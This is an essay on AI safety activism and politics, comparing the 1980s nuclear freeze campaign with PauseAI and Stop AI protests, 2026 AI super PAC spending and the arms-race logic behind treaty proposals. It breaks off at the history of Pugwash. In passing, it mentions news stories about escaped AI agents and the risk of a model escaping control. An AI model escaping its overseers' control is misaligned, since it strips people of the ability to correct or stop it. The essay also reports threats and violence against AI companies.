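Organizers put a nuclear weapons freeze to voters in western Massachusetts in November 1980. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it, including 30 of the 33 that chose Ronald Reagan for president that day. In March 1982 more than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed it. Activists also met in living rooms and proposed resolutions to churches, unions and professional associations, which almost always passed them, according to Truthout's *Reviving the Nuclear Disarmament Movement*.

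Support from doctors and Catholic bishops made the campaign hard to dismiss. Physicians for Social Responsibility gave talks on what one bomb would do to the audience's city and how few hospitals would be left to treat burn victims. In May 1983 the American Catholic bishops called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons.

On June 12, 1982, between half a million and a million people rallied in New York's Central Park. That fall, voters approved nuclear freeze measures in nine of the ten states that voted on them, and national support in polls was 72%. The Federation of American Scientists, the atomic scientists' longtime lobby, had predicted in April that legislators who opposed the freeze might lose elections over it, as opponents of the anti-abortion movement had.

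Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, turned the demand for a nuclear freeze into a resolution. The House rejected a version in August 1982, by 204 votes to 202, then passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149. But the resolution did not bind the president, and later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. Some critics on the left had warned that politicians could easily endorse the freeze without changing much. The Senate rejected the resolution in October by 58 to 40.

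The movement then faded quickly. News coverage fell off after 1983, and in 1984 Walter Mondale, a Democrat who supported the freeze, lost the presidential election to Reagan in a landslide, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Freeze campaign*. Reagan had also given worried voters other reasons for hope. In March 1983 he proposed a defense that would make nuclear missiles useless, and from January 1984 he talked much more about negotiating. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons throughout, so the campaign never got the freeze it asked for.

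### Did the campaign move Reagan?

Historians disagree about whether the campaign changed Reagan's policy. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, gives the movement a good deal of credit. Truthout goes further, saying that the freeze campaign and its allies abroad forced Reagan to reverse his priorities.

Reagan's officials seem to have taken the protesters seriously. In the spring of 1982 the White House set up a group drawn from several departments to counter the campaign's influence on public opinion. Miller's article from the time, *The Freeze Debate Heats Up*, described the administration as on the defensive. In November 1981 Reagan had proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. According to an account on History News Network, Richard Burt of the State Department had a drink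 with the activist Mary Kaldor on the evening of the proposal and told her, with a chuckle, that the idea had come from the protesters' banners.

The zero option is better evidence for the influence of European protesters than of the American freeze campaign, which was still small in 1981. Officials also hoped the offer would undercut the protesters, and many expected Moscow to refuse it.

Reagan's admirers credit his military buildup instead. ZNetwork's *It was the summer* quotes George Bush as saying that the Russians couldn't keep up, and the Cold War would still be going on if the country had listened to "all those nuclear freezers". Other explanations include Reagan's horror of nuclear weapons, his alarm on learning in late 1983 that a NATO exercise had frightened the Soviets, and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985.

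The timing suggests that the movement had a modest influence. Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, when the campaign was near its height, and softened his language more than a year before Gorbachev took power. But when he signed the treaty abolishing medium-range missiles in December 1987, the freeze campaign had largely collapsed, and he needed a willing Soviet leader to reach the agreement. Protest probably made it harder for him to refuse to negotiate. An offer he had made partly to quiet protesters was also available when Gorbachev was ready to accept it.

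### PauseAI, Stop AI and the marches of 2026

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said that its first British protest drew two people (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*).

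PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Two early activists in the United States, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to block doors and risk arrest, so Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, expelled them. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which demands a permanent global ban on superintelligence. Police arrested protesters in February 2025 for locking the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office.

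Later that year Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Michael Trazzi did the same for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. In *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Trazzi told Transformer that a company can ignore a one-day protest but not someone who comes back every day. The hunger strikers made their demand of companies rather than governments, though no company could meet it without letting its rivals get ahead.

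The protests grew in 2026. In July, hundreds of people marched between the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). In August, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and a run of stories appeared about escaped AI agents, tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days.

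Far fewer people turned out than signed up. That same month, a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a software conference in San Francisco drew about two dozen people, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). On October 20, a new group called Irreplaceable organized a "Freeze AI Now" walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office.

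On November 21 PauseAI held what it called its largest rally so far, in London. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at about 1,000, and CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* gives a similar figure. That is roughly a thousandth of the higher estimates for Central Park. On December 5 hundreds more marched through London with the climate group Extinction Rebellion and a new group, Pull The Plug. Several hundred people joined a PauseAI demonstration in Stockholm the same day, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026).

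### Agreeing with a demand and caring about it

Many more people agree with the protesters than join them. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found that 51% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. But in the same survey, only 4% chose AI when asked which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war.

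Other polls also show that many people worry about AI but rank existential risk low among their concerns. Reuters and Ipsos found in May 2023 that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, and 64% of respondents to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll wanted to hold off on superintelligence. In Britain, 72% told the Ada Lovelace Institute in its latest survey that laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. But when the Seismic Foundation asked people in 2025 to rank their worries about AI, existential risk came last.

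People can easily say yes to a pollster and may never think about the subject again, so how they rank issues is a better guide to what they will vote or march for. The exit poll from the November 2026 election suggests that AI had become a priority for many voters, though it did not separate AI from data centers.

The nuclear freeze campaign also had difficulty turning public support into votes. Most Americans supported a freeze, but in 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had promised one.

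### The argument over building a movement

Supporters of a mass movement argue that governments will not restrain a rich industry until voters make them. Quiet advocacy produced President Biden's executive order and parts of the EU's AI Act, but President Trump revoked the order and the EU moved to delay and weaken the act. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that climate campaigners learned long ago not to trust the oil industry. He thinks some safety advocates still wrongly treat certain AI companies as the good guys.

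Miller's model is the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular pressure and defeated a business deeply embedded in the economy. Banning the trade took 20 years, from 1787 to 1807, and ending slavery itself took about three more decades, which is too long for someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues against a mass movement because the useful demands in AI policy keep changing with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now have an obsolete demand, but its members might see a new one as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths, but nobody can see the probability of extinction fall. Members may drift toward causes with more visible results, such as jobs, the environment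 or hostility to big companies.

Leicht also fears that organized protest will discredit existing public concern. Legislators pay attention to 5,000 activists because they see them as a sign of much wider concern. If legislators learn that a foundation paid to assemble those activists, they may dismiss everyone else who agrees with them. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for one constituency on one subject, as the youth group Encode does.

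The events of 2026 support his prediction of drift. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* cites misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage as grievances and does not mention extinction. At an October protest in San Francisco for a freeze on AI, some people carried signs about data centers' water use. The partners on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page include the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United, and most of the others are also on the left. De Simone has said that AI safety must avoid becoming a partisan cause "at all costs".

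Leicht was also right that opponents would call the protests fake. Eastman (2026) did so in September in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. But movements face that charge whoever organizes them. Reagan said in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped to instigate the freeze movement, but the FBI later found that the Soviets did not control it. The House still passed the resolution six months after Reagan's accusation, probably because so many representatives had seen their own constituents vote for a freeze, which is much harder to dismiss than a rally of two dozen people.

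His objection about outdated demands has held up less well. PauseAI no longer uses GPT-4 as a reference point. Miller now asks companies not to develop "the next generation of AI", and a freeze likewise means stopping at whatever level developers have reached. This wording stays current, but legislators still have to work out which models it covers.

The supporters' central claim, that public pressure makes governments act, is hard to confirm. On the day of a PauseAI protest at Downing Street in September, the prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, said that the government needed to "heed the warnings", but she meant warnings from people developing the technology. In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that AI tools had been used in a cyberattack on a government department. He warned that the world was at a "tipping point", according to Digital Journal's *World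 at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). PauseAI UK's membership also surged after warnings from AI company staff. In each case insiders and incidents seem to have drawn more attention than protesters did. A movement could still matter by keeping up the pressure after news coverage fades, as freeze activists did for about three years, but AI protest has not yet been large enough to test this.

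### Threats and violence

Leicht also warned that opponents would blame the whole field for the actions of a movement's worst members. On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because a man from Stop AI had reportedly expressed interest in hurting them (WIRED, *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*).

Stop AI said that its co-founder, Kirchner, had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and had renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him, told the police and warned the large AI companies. He then disappeared and was still missing the following April. Stop AI's public statement ended, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this ending was badly misjudged on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety.

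PauseAI US condemned the threat and explained its precautions. Its volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organizers turn away signs that show blood or could read as a threat, and one volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the sidewalk.

In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, including one that said it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the group told him it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. New details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July, according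 to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that young and anxious followers can turn to extreme action when prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, even if nobody calls for violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* blames the same rhetoric for Kirchner's radicalization. Kirchner had said that letting OpenAI build superintelligence would be equivalent to allowing the murder of people he loved.

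Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the existence of protest groups. He says that ignoring their concerns can itself cause resentment, as it did with the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to breaking machines. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) assign some responsibility to AI's promoters, because people who hear that disruption is inevitable may become desperate. There are too few cases to tell whether the protest groups' rhetoric or the promoters' matters more, and the same person may well have heard both.

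Violent threats against AI companies were rising by July, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026). In September, protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti urging people to burn data centers (Wilkins, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, 2026). Companies have begun to respond with monitoring as well as guards, and *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes a project that could also affect peaceful protesters.

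### The radical flank effect

An extreme group can change how people see the moderate groups that share its cause. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. The extreme group can help moderates by drawing attention to the subject or making their demands look reasonable, but it can also hurt them if the public or the government stops distinguishing between the two.

The sociologist Herbert Haines found that outside donors gave much more to moderate civil rights organizations in the 1960s as militant ones grew more prominent. In experiments published in 2022 by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, people who read about fictional activist groups supported a moderate group more if they had also read about one with more extreme tactics, because the moderates then seemed less radical. A group with more extreme goals but ordinary tactics had no such effect.

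Evidence from real protests supports the same conclusion, though the effects are small. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for several days. Surveys of the same people before and after found that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%, mostly among those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Transformer cites the similar case of Insulate Britain, which blocked roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the roadblocks, but researchers at Social Change Lab credit them with drawing attention to insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes.

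These groups obstructed traffic without attacking anyone. Violence seems to have a different effect. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied campaigns against governments from 1900 to 2006 and found that an armed wing gave nonviolent campaigners no general advantage and tended to reduce participation. That finding concerns revolutions and independence struggles, so it may apply only loosely to a campaign for a law, but the risk of violence would probably still deter some people, such as parents with children, from joining a march.

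Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if people see the two as clearly separate, but doubts that people will see them that way in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both protesters and policy researchers. PauseAI has tried hard to distance itself from Stop AI, expelling Stop AI's founders and refusing to work with the group. But the two groups still have similar names and a shared history, and *Fortune* introduced them under a single headline after the attack on Altman's home.

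## Spending money in elections

Leo Szilard's petition against using the atomic bomb never reached President Truman, and by 1962 he was trying to influence elections instead. That year he founded the Council for a Livable World, at first called the Council for Abolishing War, and asked supporters to give 2% of their income to candidates who favored arms control. He concentrated on the Senate, because it votes on treaties, and on states with few people, because a campaign in South Dakota cost far less than one in New York and the winner had the same vote. That fall the Council's supporters sent roughly $20,000 to George McGovern, a Democrat running in South Dakota, who won by 597 votes.

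The margin was so small that the money could easily have decided the race, but so could almost anything else that helped McGovern. It is less clear what the donors gained. McGovern voted for the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, but the Senate approved it 80 to 19, so it would have passed without him.

### Fairshake

The cryptocurrency industry spent on elections on a much larger scale in 2024, mostly through the super PAC Fairshake. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counts $132.9 million in crypto spending across 67 seats that year. The largest share, $40.1 million, went to the Ohio Senate race, where Sherrod Brown, a Democrat the industry opposed, lost his seat. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who wanted unwelcome regulations, and giving money to allies and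 possible allies in both parties. According to White's newsletter, Citation Needed, the ads typically did not mention cryptocurrency.

Election spending works best through fear. A legislator who has seen Fairshake spend $40 million in Ohio may keep quiet about crypto even if the group spends nothing in her state. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

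A high win rate adds to the fear, but a super PAC can easily get one by backing likely winners. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that 53 of the 58 candidates crypto super PACs spent on in 2024 were elected. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates those races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losing candidates. Ohio was again the most expensive race, and this time Brown won despite $64 million in crypto money against him.

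### How the AI groups differ

Leading the Future, the AI industry's main network, started in August 2025. According to Citation Needed, it openly copied Fairshake and shares a strategist with it. Besides the Brockmans' $25 million, it received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A linked 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

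Ads funded by AI super PACs seldom made the case for overriding state AI laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat because he had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Candidates elected with such help know who paid for the ads, but they have no mandate from voters to deregulate AI.

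Public First, which wants binding rules for frontier developers, formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead its party arms, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) puts Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, the group's nonprofit, at $40 million. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own.

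Sledge notes that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. This restriction matters less than it may seem. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC backing its favorite candidate in New York, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). If Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's educational work, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on campaigns without having to name those donors.

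Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mainly attack candidates. Two Democratic operatives formed Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). AI company employees, teachers' unions and others fund the group, which wants to make the AI industry's support embarrassing for a candidate. Like Public First, it has both a super PAC and a nonprofit. Tomorrow Together is also a Democratic group, and one of its founders, Rob Flaherty, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. It promised limits on AI and data centers, and spent all its money in races against Republicans.

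| Network | Known funding | Spending on federal races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75.8 million in its super PACs by July 2026 | $28.4 million by mid-October |
| Public First | $40 million from Anthropic to its nonprofit, plus other donors | $20.8 million by July |
| Guardrails Alliance | $11.7 million by mid-October, including its nonprofit | $1.2 million by mid-October against Leading the Future's candidates |
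| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | $6.5 million |
| Fairshake, for comparison | $204.3 million by July | $154.5 million |

Leading the Future gave a much higher figure, announcing in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may be money held by the nonprofit and promised donations, such as the second $25 million that Brockman withheld after staff complained. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes Sledge's findings that the network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

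### Why the published totals disagree

Curi reported in mid-October that the safety side had spent $48 million. Gage's total is lower, at $44.4 million, even though it runs to November 6, so the two must be counting different things.

Curi's figure covers money from groups and individual donors, including AI researchers. Gage's covers only independent expenditures, the money super PACs report spending for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. She includes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together along with Public First and its allies. Her source is a tracker that uses Federal Election Commission data and follows a selected list of committees, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. Adding the two totals would count most of the money twice.

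By Gage's count, the industry's side spent $27.9 million, so groups that wanted tighter rules outspent it by about 60%. White's total for all AI super PACs is $79 million and Gage's is $72.3 million, probably because White follows a somewhat different list. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure of more than $180 million. It counts what AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups, whether or not the groups had spent it on candidates.

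These totals may still rise, since committees had until December 3 to file their post-election reports. Late spending is easy to miss. For one Senate candidate in South Carolina, Gage found $3.2 million in federal records and $4.8 million in press reports.

### The New York primary

The most expensive AI contest of the year was the June Democratic congressional primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote.

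Neither network gained much from its spending. Fortune (2026) points out that Lasher, who beat Bores, promised to pursue the same AI rules, and he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future may have wanted Bores's defeat mainly as a warning to other politicians. If so, the warning did not deter many Democrats. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races running ads against technology companies or data centers.

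Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* suggests why the Fairshake method worked less well for AI. Only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, so few voters cared how Congress regulated it. AI had angered many more voters, so a candidate could gain votes by attacking the companies that threatened her.

### The results in November

Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats on November 3, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), and more than 40 House seats, according to Gage. The table lists the main general election races in which AI groups spent money, using sums from Stan and from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that favors the AI industry. You Can Push Back is a super PAC funded by the crypto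 billionaire Chris Larsen, but supports AI regulation.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: about $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost to Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost to Troy Jackson (D) |
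| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Colorado 8th District | You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary; Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost to Shomari Figures (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost to Don Davis (D) |
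| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and lost all three competitive races it entered. It finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. By then the network had moved far from its original purpose. Hashim and Irwin noted, for example, that it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

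The Democrats Public First backed did well. Besides Rutinel, they included Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, including Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Scott Singer in Florida and Marques in Alabama. Ricketts was the main exception.

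Those defeats set back the plan to make AI safety a bipartisan cause, since fewer Republicans in Congress now owe the safety side anything. Republicans with every sort of view on AI lost that night, so the defeats do not show that supporting safety rules hurt the candidates.

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers and went against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, set conditions for large operators seeking tax breaks.

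These measures had no party labels, so the Democratic landslide explains their results less well than it explains a Republican senator's defeat. The results are good evidence that data centers are unpopular where people have organized against them, but opponents are most likely to force a vote in towns where they expect to win.

### Did the money change any results?

Gage credits Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance with a perfect record because all 11 of their general election targets lost. That total counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, since both groups opposed him. Nine of the 10 people targeted were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

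A perfect record is less surprising than it sounds. If each of the nine Republicans already had a 90% chance of losing and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39% of the time without any involvement from AI groups. The true figure would be higher, because a national swing against a party tends to defeat many of its candidates together.

Republicans also lost where AI super PACs had spent nothing. Citation Needed lists Zach Nunn of Iowa and Mike Lawler of New York as incumbents defeated in races where it could trace no such spending. In Florida's 25th District, the industry's network backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the safety network backed the Republican, Singer. Moskowitz won, so the result there followed party rather than which network backed the candidate. The defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, is harder to attribute to the wave because he is a Democrat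 from Los Angeles, but a single race can't show what caused it. Guardrails Alliance had opposed him despite complaints from other Democrats that such attacks could help elect Republicans.

A fairer test would take Republican seats that forecasters rated alike before AI groups began to spend, and compare how the vote changed from the previous election in seats with and without that spending. If Republicans lost an average of nine points where the groups attacked them and eight points elsewhere, the attacks would account for about one point. Margins are more useful here than wins and losses, because one point changes the winner only in a very close race.

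Even that comparison could be misleading. Groups prefer races they expect to win, perhaps because private polls gave them information missing from the public ratings. Other donors also spend in the same races, and in Ohio the crypto industry spent many times as much as the AI groups. The best solution would be for a super PAC to randomize its spending. If it had enough money for ten of twenty similar districts, it could choose the ten at random, or it could randomize which towns see its ads first. Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let political scientists do something similar with television ads in 2006. The ads raised his support substantially, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week.

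Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated in a 2018 paper combining 49 field experiments that campaign contact and advertising, on average, persuade almost nobody in a general election. They found more evidence of persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. That favors spending early, as both large AI networks did. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) describes a plausible success in North Carolina, where Public First spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee and she finished little more than 1,000 votes ahead. Many other primary victories are weaker evidence that the spending mattered. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* mentions two Texas Republicans whose races were never close, although Leading the Future's Republican arm spent more than $1.25 million on them.

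The issue of AI may have moved some voters regardless of what the groups spent. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, though larger shares named government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war.

The money can also influence laws without swaying any voters. If incumbents believe that AI money ended ten careers, they may support regulation to avoid being next, even if the ten would have lost anyway. Both camps therefore have a reason to advertise their win rates. To detect this effect, researchers would have to compare the votes on AI bills in the new Congress of legislators who fear a challenge with those of similar colleagues in safe seats.

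### Is the safety side's money industry money too?

Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on election spending, counts Anthropic among the AI companies buying influence, alongside people from OpenAI. The Nation (2026) goes further and describes the whole contest as a fight between technology billionaires. Its best example is the North Carolina primary, where Foushee's opponent, Nida Allam, had promised to take on the AI lobby. Public First may therefore have spent money to keep a critic of the industry out of Congress. Citation Needed also records the suspicion that Anthropic favors policies that would help its own business.

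The usual reply is that the two networks want opposite things. Leading the Future wants to override state laws, while Public First campaigns for rules that would bind its own largest known funder. Many safety-side donors also have no company to protect. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he started giving because he had watched crypto money shape candidates' positions in 2024 and did not want the same to happen with AI.

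This reply is convincing for Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which attack politicians for taking the industry's side, but weaker for Public First, because it does not rule out regulatory capture. It also doesn't address Campaign Legal Center's broader complaint that a few very rich donors drown out everyone else, whichever laws they favor. Safety donors can say that if they alone stopped giving, Leading the Future would be unopposed. That is a reason to keep spending under the present rules and also to support changing them.

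Public First could show its independence by spending heavily on a candidate whose demands would seriously harm Anthropic. El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, would be one example, because he called in October for a ban on superintelligence and on AI that improves itself.

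## Seeking agreement between countries

Advocates who fear a catastrophe usually end up wanting a treaty. Even the strictest law from the new Congress would bind only developers within reach of US courts, and a model that escaped control elsewhere could still harm Americans. By contrast, a national law can satisfy someone worried about biased hiring software, because French rules protect French applicants whatever China does.

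### The arms-race argument

Supporters of treaties and opponents of national rules start from the same four premises:

1. The country that leads in frontier AI will gain a large economic and military advantage.
2. Restraint would slow a country's developers enough to cost it the lead.
3. Rivals would not slow down in return.
4. A catastrophe that began in one country would harm the others.

If all four are true, a country that stops alone gives up the advantage and still faces much of the danger. Opponents of regulation conclude that the United States should keep racing, and advocates that the leading countries should stop together.

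Each premise is open to dispute. A country that uses AI widely may gain more than the one that builds the best model, although a short lead in hacking or weapons could still be decisive. The second premise applies to a long moratorium but barely to incident reports. The fourth applies to an escaped model or an engineered pandemic, but people who think such events are very unlikely see little need for a treaty.

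The third premise is easy to believe without evidence. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project to beat Germany to the bomb, but Germany had given up serious work on one by 1942. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in making AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. Bessent, however, thinks American companies must keep that lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models.

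How much leaders fear the technology itself also matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if two countries race, 15% if only one does, and 5% if neither does. Suppose each government would accept 12 percentage points of extra risk to gain the lead, and as many to avoid falling behind. One country's scores would then be:

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | −20 | 12 − 15 = −3 |
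| **Stop** | −12 − 15 = −27 | −5 |

Each country scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score −20, though both would prefer the −5 they would get if both stopped. AI companies face the same prisoner's dilemma. But if leaders came to believe that one racer creates the same 20% risk as two, racing against a rival that had stopped would score −8, which is worse than stopping. Each government would then stop if it were sure that the other had.

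The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why advocates care how frightened leaders are. Leaders who are frightened enough need only reassurance that others are keeping to the agreement, which inspectors might provide. Less frightened leaders would also need to face penalties for cheating.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a race is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. Spending on safety can also raise the risk in this model by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

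### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee advising the State Department proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make material for a bomb. Because no country could lawfully run such a plant, inspectors who found a country running one would not have had to work out what it was for.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added to it the conditions that no country could veto the punishment of violators and that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy their bombs first and discuss controls afterward. In July, with talks under way, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific. A UN commission endorsed Baruch's plan in December by 10 votes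 to 0, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union was set to veto the plan in the Security Council.

Scholars disagree about what went wrong. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviets saw the proposal as an attempt to make US dominance permanent. Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945 to build a bomb and would hardly have let foreigners inspect it.

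An AI treaty would face the same problem with the order of steps. A treaty that froze development at its present level would leave American companies ahead, so China would have reason to see it as Gromyko saw Baruch's plan. Boudreaux and colleagues point out that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

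### Pugwash and the test-ban treaty

In 1955 Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and nine others called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had quit the Manhattan Project, helped organize the meetings that followed. The participants came as individuals, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments, although the Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend.

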